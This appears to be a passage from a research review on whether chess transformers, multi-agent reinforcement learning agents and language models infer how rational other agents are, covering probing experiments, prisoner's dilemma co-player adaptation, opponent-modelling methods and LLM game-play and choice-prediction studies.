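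Chess also avoids two problems with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The players in the training games varied widely in skill, so learning to estimate skill was useful during training. Players are also assumed to want to win, so an observer doesn't have to decide whether a bad move reflects poor planning or an unusual goal. However, Karvonen measured how well the models played, not how well they predicted particular people. A closer test of a model as an observer would subtract the skill vector during a strong player's game and check whether the model starts to predict the mistakes that weaker players make.

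### Networks that receive the skill rating

Later chess studies examine models that receive the player's rating as an input, so they can't show whether a network infers skill, but they help to show how it uses the rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer trained to predict human moves at a given rating. They collected over a million positions in which the model predicts a serious mistake at the lowest ratings and the best move at the highest.

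Probes trained to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, had an average accuracy of about 96%, which hardly changed with the rating. This is not very surprising, because the board is the same at every rating and the facts can be worked out from it.

Jiao and colleagues got a more telling result by retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into moves. With a separate final layer for each concept, the network chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions in the lowest rating band, up from 14.4%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in that band. The activations for a weak player therefore contain enough information to find the best move, in much the same form as the activations for a strong player.

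A retrained final layer is in effect another probe, so this result shows that the information is available in the network, but not that the original network uses it. Jiao and colleagues also amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the weights. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

These results fit the Boltzmann policy, in which a lower β makes an agent's choices less reliable but leaves the value of each move unchanged. When Maia-2 simulates a weak player, it seems to keep much of the information needed to find the best move but select moves differently. An observer that expected a detour might similarly retain information about the direct path. In that case, finding the direct path in its activations would not show whether it expected the agent to take that path.

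The rating affects these networks in more than one place. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the related Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. He removed each head in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the network's score for a move. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most for forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) lay an average of 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece. The shift also occurred for blunders, which become less likely at higher ratings, so it doesn't only reflect the network's confidence in good moves. Searching for competence in a single layer could therefore miss part of its effect.

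Even a model that receives a player's rating may infer more about the player. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that earlier positions from the game improve Maia-3's predictions, most for low-rated players, and suggests that this is because those positions carry information about the player. Researchers could test this by holding the rating fixed and probing the model for other traits, such as a tendency to overlook threats.

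### An agent's randomness

A rating combines many abilities, so it doesn't directly measure the efficiency parameter β. The closest experiment to a test for β uses a small, three-layer decision transformer, a sequence model that takes an agent's observations, its actions and the reward still to come, and predicts the next action. Its developer trained it on 24,000 episodes from one agent in a gridworld. The agent sees a ball or a key at the start of a corridor and has to walk to the matching object at the other end.

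The agent chose its actions at a sampling temperature of 1 in a third of the episodes and at 5 in the rest. Temperature divides the agent's score for each action, so it works like the inverse of β. If one of two actions scores 3 points lower than the other, the agent takes it about 5% of the time at temperature 1 and 35% at temperature 5. The model had to predict both versions of the agent without a label to distinguish them.

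The model's predictions were more spread out when the reward input was set to zero, as one might expect if it associated failure with the more random agent. They also seemed to shift towards that agent when the developer forced the model off its usual route. If that shift was real, the model was inferring randomness from behaviour. But the observation is informal and has no figures, and the reward input is itself a clue to the agent's temperature.

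The developer patched in activations from an episode with the other starting object. This changed the model's choice at the end of the corridor, so the choice depended on the model's memory of the starting object. No probe or intervention tested whether the model represents temperature. A simple next step would be to hold the reward input constant and train a probe to predict which temperature produced the past actions.

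### How to test the benchmark's observers

No one seems to have published a probe or an intervention for efficiency in any of the observers tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. BC-RNN would be a convenient place to start because its only record of an agent's past is the context vector, *c*. The intervention would need to change only the part of *c* that concerns efficiency, because replacing the whole vector would have the same effect as showing the network a different history.

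Karvonen's method suggests a way to do this. Researchers could show the observer efficient and inefficient histories that contain the same barriers, and compute:

v = (average *c* after inefficient histories) − (average *c* after efficient histories)

Researchers could then add *v* to the context vector of a new, efficient agent on a new map. If the observer represents and uses efficiency, it should become less confident that the agent will take the direct path, but still expect the agent to go to the same object. Random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. To check that *v* doesn't just represent one shape of path, they could compute it from agents that zigzag and test it on agents that walk in curves.

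However, BC-RNN outputs a single movement, which could hide the effect. Suppose the network comes to represent an inefficient agent as equally likely to set off 60 degrees to the left or right of its goal. The sideways parts of the two steps cancel out, so the average is a step straight towards the goal, half as long as either. A researcher looking for a predicted detour would see none, even though the intervention had worked. An observer that gives a probability for each possible action would be better.

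## Evidence from play with other agents

The observers described so far only watch other agents. When a network plays with another agent, called its co-player, each one's actions affect the other's reward. A network trained by reinforcement learning will adapt to its co-player if adapting earns more reward. It only has to tell co-players apart when the best responses to them differ, and the best response may be the same for two co-players that differ in rationality.

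### What reward requires a network to learn

The main example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, as used in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

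In a single round, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating. In a repeated game, cooperating can earn more overall if it makes the co-player more likely to cooperate later. The table shows what the learner earns per round, excluding the first, if the co-player responds only to the learner's last move.

| Co-player | Chance it cooperates after the learner cooperates | Chance it cooperates after the learner defects | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting |
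|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the learner's last move | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Usually copies it | 90% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Cooperation is the better policy when it raises the co-player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. To choose correctly, the learner only needs to know how likely the co-player is to cooperate if the learner cooperates and if it defects. A co-player that always defects might be a careful reasoner that expects defection in return, or a broken program that can only defect. The best response to both is the same, so the learner gets no extra reward for distinguishing them.

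The learner doesn't even need to estimate the percentages. It could try each move for a while and keep the one that earned more. This would look like adaptation to the co-player, but the learner would record only its own results.

### A mixed population of co-players

Weis and colleagues trained networks to play games of 100 rounds. In half of its games, a network played another learning network. In the other half, it played a fixed strategy defined by five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random between 0 and 1. They didn't give the network a label for the kind of co-player it had, so it could only infer this from the moves.

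The networks were small GRUs with 128 memory units. They are recurrent, like the LSTM observers on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Weis and colleagues trained them in two ways:

- **A2C (advantage actor-critic)** is a standard reinforcement learning method. The network reads the history of the game and outputs its next move, and training makes moves more likely if they earned more than expected.
- **Predictive policy improvement (PPI)** is a new method in which the network learns to predict the whole sequence of observations, rewards and its own actions. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, and then shifts its choice towards the option that did better. The researchers retrained the network on the results over 30 phases, adding 20,000 games each time.

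With both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other. Partway through training, they were already treating different co-players differently within a single game. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't reward cooperation, while their games with other learners moved towards cooperation. Their weights don't change during a game, so this adaptation, called in-context learning, takes place in the networks' running memory.

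The players all have the same payoffs, so their goals don't differ as those of two agents seeking different objects would. The fixed co-players differ from one another only in strategy. The learners differ from them in something closer to rationality, because training pushes the learners to increase their reward, while the fixed co-players follow random strategies that nobody designed to increase anything. But the learners also change their behaviour during the game and respond to events from many rounds ago. A network could use these differences to recognise a learner without estimating how well it pursues its reward.

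### How adaptation leads to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain why training against random strategies would make selfish networks cooperate with each other. Their explanation depends on extortion, a way of exploiting a player that adapts.

Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates, and never after its co-player defects. The co-player earns 0.2 points per round by always cooperating (2 × 0.6 − 1) and nothing by always defecting. A co-player that adapts to maximise its own reward will therefore cooperate. The extorter then earns 1.4 points per round (2 − 0.6), more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

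Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against the random fixed strategies. When they tested it on particular strategies, it found the best response to each within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's attempts to extort the other made the other more cooperative, first within games and then, as training continued, from the start.

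The third result depends on the extorters also being able to adapt. Two copies of the fixed extorter in the example above would soon stop cooperating, because each cooperates only 60% of the time after the other does.

A new A2C agent earned more from the frozen agent than PPI did (about 1.25 compared with about 0.9), but the A2C agents were less reliable. When two A2C extorters played each other, they first moved towards cooperation, then in some training runs returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also suspect that the A2C extorter had found a complex strategy tailored to its particular opponent's weaknesses.

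An extorter benefits from its co-player's tendency to adapt, but it may not represent that tendency. Over many games, training reinforces patterns of moves that bring in more reward. If one of these patterns makes an adaptive co-player cooperate, the extorter will learn it whether or not anything in its memory represents the co-player as adaptive.

### What the ablations show

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up to find out which ones produced cooperation. In one ablation, they gave the network information about its co-player at the start of each game: the full list of probabilities if the co-player had a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if it was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so that learners played only each other. The networks ended up defecting against each other in both cases, and Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer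 the co-player's strategy is critical to cooperation.

The two ablations are similar in effect. When a row of zeros identifies the co-player as a learner, the network can use a separate policy for those games, so what it has learned about adapting to fixed strategies need not carry over. Its games with other learners are then much the same as if it had never played the fixed strategies. The ablations are therefore good evidence that uncertainty about the co-player matters, but they don't show what the network infers to resolve it.

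For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also changed the pretraining data. The network is normally pretrained to predict 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but in this ablation the games contained purely random moves. The A2C agents had no such pretraining and still defected, so this change can't explain the whole result.

Researchers have probed and edited the memories of other trained agents, but Weis and colleagues did not do this with their networks. A useful test would add fixed co-players that pursue the game's reward with varying reliability, and compare how the network treats them with how it treats random strategies that cooperate equally often. If the network treated the two groups differently, and continued to do so in a game with new payoffs, its behaviour would be hard to explain as tracking only how often each co-player cooperates.

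The main lesson for the comparison of encoders is that a small recurrent network can adapt to its co-player within a game when training rewards this. This fits the results of Rabinowitz and colleagues, whose recurrent observer learned to tell agents apart when its training population varied. Weis and colleagues suggest the same mechanism could work in foundation models, which are also sequence models trained on diverse data, but they did not test any.

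### Modelling others from an agent's own view

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player sees all of the other's past moves, but in many tasks an agent sees only part of what others do. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) asked whether an agent could still model the others in such tasks. Their method is called LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling).

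LIAM's recurrent encoder reads the controlled agent's own observations and actions and produces a vector, *z*, at each step. During training, a second network called a decoder tries to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from *z*. The loss at each step is:

(reconstructed observation − true observation)² − log(probability given to the true action)

This loss can stay low only if *z* contains information about the other agents. The controlled agent chooses its actions based on its current observation and *z*, and reinforcement learning trains this policy without adjusting the encoder. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so the agent no longer needs access to the other agents' observations.

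The LIAM experiments used a communication task, a foraging task and a chase, with ten fixed co-player policies for each. LIAM generally earned more reward than a recurrent policy that had no separate model of other agents and had to learn from reward alone. In some cases it did about as well as a version that could see the other agents' observations and actions throughout. Training on reward alone can produce some adaptation, but in these tasks the policy trained that way missed useful information.

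The information may not have been about the other agents' intentions, though. In the foraging task, the controlled agent sees only four squares in each direction on a 20-by-20 grid, while the other agent sees everything. An encoder that learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations must learn to predict where the unseen food is. Those predictions would help the controlled agent even if *z* contained nothing about the other agent's intentions.

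With ten fixed policies, the encoder can also predict actions simply by recognising which of the ten the other agent is using. Some policies may be more competent than others, since such policies can be written by hand or trained with reinforcement learning. But the researchers varied whole policies, without separating competence from strategy. In the communication task, the other agent also has to reach a landmark of its own colour, which changes from game to game, so its immediate goal varies too.

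*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaces the recurrent encoder with a transformer of four layers, each with four attention heads. The transformer reads the controlled agent's recent rewards, actions and observations as a sequence, and its output at each observation serves as the model of the other agents. As in LIAM, a decoder reconstructs the other agents' observations and actions only during training. The other agents again follow fixed policies, some written by hand and others learned. They may therefore differ in competence as well as strategy, but the design doesn't separate the two.

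Wallace and colleagues tested TransAM on a chase, a navigation task, foraging and the cooking game Overcooked. They compared it with three recurrent methods, including LIAM, and with an earlier transformer method adapted to use only local information. They report that TransAM modelled the other agents more accurately and earned higher rewards.

LIAM is the closest comparison because its decoder has the same targets as TransAM's, but TransAM also receives the controlled agent's past rewards, which LIAM's encoder does not. Rewards can reveal what the agent can't see, such as whether a partner out of view has done its part. The policy network in these experiments also contains an LSTM layer, so the agent is not purely transformer-based. A controlled test would give both encoders the same inputs and a similar number of parameters, as Bortoletto and colleagues partly did when they put an LSTM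 into IRENE. Without such a test, TransAM's advantage is only weak evidence that attention itself improves results.

*CooT* (2026) extends the approach to unfamiliar partners, presenting a transformer designed to adapt to them during play without further training. It emphasises a variety of partner behaviours, which doesn't by itself separate a partner's rationality from its strategy.

### Predicting the opponent before moving

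LIAM and TransAM give the policy a vector that might contain almost anything about the other agents. *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Xie, 2025) instead uses a prediction of the opponent's next action, which is easier to interpret. The transformer first makes this prediction, then adds it to its own input and chooses an action in response.

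The name comes from self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs match what it observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise. Training therefore rewards both accurate predictions of the opponent's action and good responses. The network learns both from recorded games. It learns to respond by imitating the recorded player, on the assumption that this player was already responding optimally.

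Li and Xie tested the method on a version of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The training data came from a tournament between well-known strategies, in which each pair played 100 rounds. The opponents had the same payoffs and differed only in strategy.

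The network predicted its opponents' moves with 97.8% average accuracy against 17 strategies that Li and Xie describe as training strategies. Against most of them, its accuracy was 99%, or one wrong prediction in 100 rounds. Li and Xie then tested it against ten new strategies that choose each move based on one player's last move and the other player's last two. Average accuracy fell to 90.9%, with nine results between 84% and 99% and one at 56%. The network still earned the highest total in both tournaments.

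These are good results, but the opponents follow fixed rules, and a network that has inferred a rule can predict nearly every move without representing why a player would follow it or whether following it is sensible. Accurate predictions may not have been necessary for good play either. The network got the same normalised reward, 135.07, against two of the new strategies, although it predicted one with 96% accuracy and the other with 56%.

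### Did the network learn from punishment?

Li and Xie describe a game against Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The network cooperated for a few rounds, then defected. Pavlov defected in the next round, and the network later began cooperating again. Li and Xie interpret this as the network learning its lesson.

The payoffs make this interpretation doubtful. When the network defects against a cooperating Pavlov, it gets 5 points. If it defects again while Pavlov punishes it, it gets 1 point, and Pavlov then returns to cooperation. The network earns 6 points over the two rounds, the same as if it had cooperated twice, so it had no loss to learn from. Pavlov resumes cooperating only after both players defect in the same round, so the network must have defected at least once more after its first defection. It may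 have been reproducing a sequence that often appeared in the tournament.

Its play against a strategy that always cooperates supports this suspicion. The best response is to defect every time, but the network sometimes cooperated. Li and Xie suggest that it had memorised periodic sequences from the training data. The assumption that the recorded player responds optimally also fails in parts of this tournament, because some players always cooperate, even against one that always defects. However, the network has some guidance on which player to imitate because, like other decision transformers, it receives a target for its total reward. Li and Xie searched for the target that worked best.

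### Competent and incompetent prey

Li and Xie's other experiments come closer to testing rationality. The transformer controls three predators that chase a faster prey. The training recordings show only one prey policy. At test, the prey might follow that policy or another trained one, move at random, or stay still, so its competence varies as well as its strategy.

The most informative comparison is with a transformer that also learned to predict the prey's action but didn't use the prediction when choosing its own. These are the results after training on games between expert players:

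| Prey at test | Score with prediction used | Score with prediction unused | Accuracy with prediction used | Accuracy with prediction unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trained policy as in the recordings | 126.2 | 122.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Another trained policy | 11.9 | 7.5 | 69% | 61% |
| Stays still | 54.9 | 32.5 | 98% | 91% |
| Moves at random | 39.0 | 38.3 | 31% | 29% |

The largest gain came against the prey that stayed still. This prey was new to the network but easy to predict, so using the prediction could help. Against the random prey, predictions were poor and using them made almost no difference. Li and Xie also tested a mixture of trained and random behaviour, but report identical scores for it in two versions of the chase, which looks like a copying error.

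The predators scored less than half as much against a motionless prey as against the trained prey, although a motionless target should be easier to catch. A network that recognised the prey's incompetence and could exploit it should have done much better. More likely, the predators had learned to chase one particular prey and only partly adjusted to others. Like the background training on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the recordings contained nothing from which the network could learn how to respond to an incompetent agent.

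### When a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

A sequence model that learns from recordings can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the world when it starts to act, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the Foundations*.

Suppose an expert is helping a partner that wants either a red object or a blue one. The expert knows which, and moves towards that object 90% of the time. A model watching the expert can infer what the partner wants from the expert's movements. If red and blue are equally common, one step towards red should raise the probability that the partner wants red from 50% to 90%.

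The model then takes the expert's place without being told what the partner wants, so it picks a direction at random and happens to step towards red. In the training data, a step towards red came from someone who probably knew that the partner wanted red. If the model treats its own step as the same evidence, it becomes 90% confident that the partner wants red. A second step towards red raises its confidence to nearly 99%, although it has learned nothing about the partner.

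The mistake lies in one term of Bayes' rule. When the model watches an expert, the probability of each goal is proportional to:

P(goal) × P(action | goal) × P(observation | goal, action)

The middle term is there because the expert's choice depended on the goal. When the model chooses the action without knowing the goal, that term should disappear:

P(goal) × P(observation | goal, action)

The model can still learn from what happens after its action, such as the partner's reaction, but not from its choice of that action. In the language of causal inference, the model should treat its own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues show that the right training signal can teach a sequence model this distinction. For example, the model can act while an expert supplies the correct action for each resulting situation. The model then trains on histories that include its own uninformed actions.

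The problem arises only when the recorded player knew something relevant that isn't in the model's input. In Li and Xie's prisoner's dilemma data, players have access only to the past moves, which are also in the model's input. The tournament pairs every strategy with every other, so a player's strategy gives no information about its opponent's. The risk is therefore small. It would be much greater for a network trained on recordings of people who know their partners well.

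Weis and colleagues' PPI agents may face a mild version of the problem. Their sequence model trains on games from all earlier phases together, and both players' policies change between phases. A cooperative move by the agent could therefore be evidence that the game comes from a phase in which its co-player was also cooperative. The model might then overestimate how much cooperation the agent's move will bring about. Weis and colleagues don't test for this, but it can't be the main cause of their results, since the A2C agents learned to cooperate without predicting any games.

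When a network only observes, every action in its input was taken by another agent and is evidence about that agent. Good results in this setting don't guarantee that the same network would make sound inferences about a co-player while playing, when its input also includes its own actions.

### What theory proves about play in context

*Transformers as Game Players* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also gives a mathematical argument that transformers can adapt during a game. The argument concerns two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The goal is for the players to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The transformer learns from recordings of an established learning algorithm, then plays a new game with its weights fixed.

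Shi and colleagues first prove that a transformer trained on enough recordings will imitate the algorithm closely, provided that some setting of its weights can represent the algorithm. They then construct such weights for two algorithms. In V-learning, each player sees only its own actions and rewards, while in VI-ULCB a single model controls both players. For V-learning, they put the results together into a limit on the average Nash gap, a measure of how much the players could gain by switching to their best responses. Up to a constant factor, the gap is at most:

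√(H⁵ · S · max(A, B) · log(SABT) / G) + T · H · S · √(log(T · S · M / δ) / N)

*G* is the number of episodes played in the new game, *H* is the number of steps in each episode, and *T* is their product. *S* is the number of states, *A* and *B* are the numbers of actions available to the players, and *N* is the number of training games. *M* measures how varied the possible transformers are, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term comes from the algorithm and shrinks with longer play, while the second comes from imperfect imitation and shrinks with more training data.

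A practical weakness of the guarantee is that longer play requires many more training games. Four times as many episodes would halve the first term, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, but would also quadruple *T*, so keeping the second term constant would take at least 16 times as many training games. The constructed transformer may also need more layers as *T* grows, so the proof doesn't show that a network of fixed size keeps improving the longer it plays. In small experiments, though, transformers trained on 20 games approached equilibrium about as well as the algorithms they imitated, and better than transformers trained on 10.

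None of this requires a model of the co-player's rationality. In the V-learning version, neither transformer sees its opponent's actions. An equilibrium strategy is meant to be safe against any opponent, and it may not exploit a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player at equilibrium chooses each move with probability one third. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while a player that noticed the pattern would win every round. Both players in the theorem run the same kind of learning algorithm, so the theorem covers differences between games but not between rational and irrational opponents.

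### Adaptation as mirror descent

The proof for VI-ULCB includes a result about a simpler method called multiplicative weights. After each round, a player using this method updates its probability for every action:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × payoff)

η (eta) sets the size of the step. Actions that would have earned a higher reward become more likely, and the others less likely. This is a standard case of mirror descent, an optimisation method that improves a policy in steps while penalising large moves away from the previous policy. Shi and colleagues show that transformer layers can carry it out.

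The rule that PPI uses to improve on its sequence model's predictions has the same form:

π(a | history) ∝ p(a | history) × exp(β · Q(history, a))

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to its own next action, and *Q* is the reward it expects after that action. The formula resembles the Boltzmann policy, but β is a setting of the learning agent and does not measure how efficient its co-player is. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so if one action is expected to earn 10 points more than another, the update raises the first action's odds relative to the second by only about 10%.

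The idea that all adaptation during play is mirror descent, carried out by the network's activations, is still a conjecture. Weis and colleagues wrote the PPI update into their program, so the update's form is not evidence about what happens inside the network. Shi and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would produce them. One could test the idea by checking whether, after each round, the log of the odds between two actions changes in proportion to the difference in their payoffs.

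Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has a *predictive equilibrium*, a state in which each agent's model predicts the games that result from everyone's current models as well as it can. Such a state exists if agents may randomise over models, and a weaker, local version exists without randomising, given some technical assumptions. They do not prove that training reaches either state or that the players cooperate there, so the claim that mixed populations lead to cooperation rests on the experiments.

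### Bounded rationality by design

In their work on generalized recursive reasoning, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead built limits on rationality into the model of the co-player. They describe players by how many steps of "I think that you think" reasoning they carry out. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. In one version, a player responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own.

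In one guessing game, for example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player in a large group should pick about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Perfectly rational players who all expected one another to be rational would pick 0. But against a group of level-1 players, 22 would be a better choice than 0. A player therefore does better if it knows how far its co-players reason.

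The co-players here differ in a form of rationality, while their goal can stay the same. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests a different form, since a level-1 player can carry out its plan perfectly and still have too simple a view of the other players. As with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program, the researchers supply the concept of limited rationality in advance, so good performance shows that the concept is useful but not that a network would learn it from reward.

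Players of this kind could, however, make a good training population for a sequence model. Researchers could train the network on several guessing games with different target fractions, without giving it each co-player's level. They could then show it a new player in one game and have it play against the same player in another. Someone who picks 33 when the target is two-thirds should pick 25 when it is half. A network that only reused the player's earlier number would predict 33 again, while one that had inferred the player's level would predict 25.

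## Evidence from language models

Large language models are transformers trained to predict text. Their training data describe both good and bad planners, who vary much more than the efficient agents in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. A model could learn from this variety to estimate how rational someone is, much as Karvonen's transformers learned to estimate a player's skill from the written moves of chess games. Researchers have looked for such estimates by having language models play simple games against fixed opponents and by asking them to predict what people will choose.

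### Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

An observer only has to predict, but a player also has to turn its predictions into good moves. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. They measure the first by the accuracy of a model's predictions. They measure the second by regret, the reward the model loses by not playing the best possible policy against that partner:

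regret = Σ (best achievable reward − reward earned)

They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that always plays the best response to the model's predictions. If this regret is low and the model's own regret is high, the model could predict its partner but did not act on its predictions.

In the simplest test, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues used a tabular learner, a small program that keeps a table of which moves have paid off. These are some of the results, with regret per round:

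| Player | Predictions correct | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 1.02 |

The figures fit a game in which a win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player choosing at random would then have a regret of 1, so the Llama 2 models without chat training gained almost nothing from predicting their partner correctly.

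The high accuracy does not by itself show that the models represent the partner as an agent. After a long list of "rock", the most likely next word is "rock", and a model can predict it without treating the list as a record of anyone's behaviour. The chat versions, whose further training moves them away from pure text prediction, generally predicted the partner slightly less well but played slightly better.

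Prompting changed both abilities, but not always together. When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral to reason step by step, its accuracy in predicting the unchanging partner's moves fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing. Its regret was 0.65, but would have been 1.00 if it had acted on those predictions, so its moves can't have depended entirely on them. Giving Mixtral its own prediction before it moved worked better than just asking it for a move, but never better than reading the move directly from the model's next-word probabilities.

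Llama 3 70B Instruct did better at rock-paper-scissors. The next table shows its regret per round against partners that always made the same move. In battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

| Prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
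| The same, with three worked examples | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Partner's next move given | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Next move given, with a reminder to maximise reward | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| *Tabular learner, for comparison* | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Even when the prompt contained the payoffs and the partner's actual next move, the model did worse than a program that had to discover the payoffs by trial and error. A leaning towards cooperation might explain some of the regret in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't explain the losses in rock-paper-scissors. The length of the prompt seems to have been part of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the history of past rounds from the last version of the prompt cut the regret from 0.77 to 0.21.

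Partners that reacted to the model were harder still. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the partner always played whatever would have beaten the model's previous move, so the model could have won every round by thinking one step ahead. Mixtral, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 2 had regrets between 0.90 and 1.30 with every prompt, compared with 0.21 for the tabular learner. The comparison somewhat favors the tabular learner, because the learner treats the last round's moves as the state of the game, and these partners use the same information. The one clear success for the language models was in battle of the sexes, where Mistral Large 2 had a regret of 0.03 with three worked examples, compared with the learner's 0.47.

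These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But Sobotka and colleagues still found a gap between predicting and acting in the open-weight models they probed in 2026, both when the models stated their beliefs and when probes decoded them. In repeated two-action games, Llama 3.1 70B's payoff was only 34.4% of the way from that of random play to that of optimal play, partly because the model was biased towards actions labelled "A". In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between predicting and acting largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

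Sobotka and colleagues also measured how much the decoded beliefs about an opponent's type changed after each new action. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the size that Bayes' rule requires in early rounds, but too small in later ones. Growing confidence doesn't explain the decline, because the updates were measured in log odds, where a given action should cause the same shift however confident the observer already is. The beliefs of a model like this could be slow to change when an opponent starts to play badly.

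### How rational do language models expect people to be?

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) measured what models expect of people in general, before seeing how a particular person behaves. It used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, each answered by at least 15 people. The researchers asked five models from 2024 what a participant would choose, then compared the answers with people's choices and with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability).

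| Model and prompt | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step-by-step reasoning | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.62 | 0.80 |
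| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.46 | 0.57 |

People's own choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models expect people to be more rational than they really are.

The paper's title is too general, though, because this holds only when the models reason step by step. When they answered directly, the two GPT-4 models followed the rule less closely than people do. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers fitted a mixture of two patterns, one that weighted outcomes by their probabilities and one that ignored the probabilities.

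The correlations also don't measure the error rate a model attributes to people. If 70% of people take the better gamble in every problem, the best guess about any one person is still the better gamble. A model that represented this error rate accurately would therefore give the same answers as one that represented people as never making mistakes. Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, with similar results, but correlation doesn't depend on scale. A model that always answered 55% for the better gamble would correlate perfectly with the rule.

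In terms of the Boltzmann policy, a high correlation shows that the model ranks options by expected value (Q), but does not determine the reliability of the choice (β). The experiment does establish a mistake about Q, because the models mostly fail to predict the systematic ways people depart from expected value, such as taking risks for small chances of a gain. GPT-4o's predictions still matched people better than the expected-value rule did (0.61 against 0.48), so its departures from the rule tended to be in the right direction.

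GPT-4o's predictions also depended on whose choices it was predicting. When Liu and colleagues asked it about monkeys instead of people, it predicted less rational choices, and these matched people's actual choices more closely than its predictions about people did. The model could evidently predict less rational behaviour but did not do so for humans by default.

The same models also had to infer preferences from choices. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain item. For instance, someone who takes an orange sweet and leaves two others probably likes orange more than someone who was offered only the orange one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian model of rational choice. When the items were electric shocks instead of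 sweets, the correlation with people's ranking fell to 0.87 and the highest correlation with a rational model fell to 0.74.

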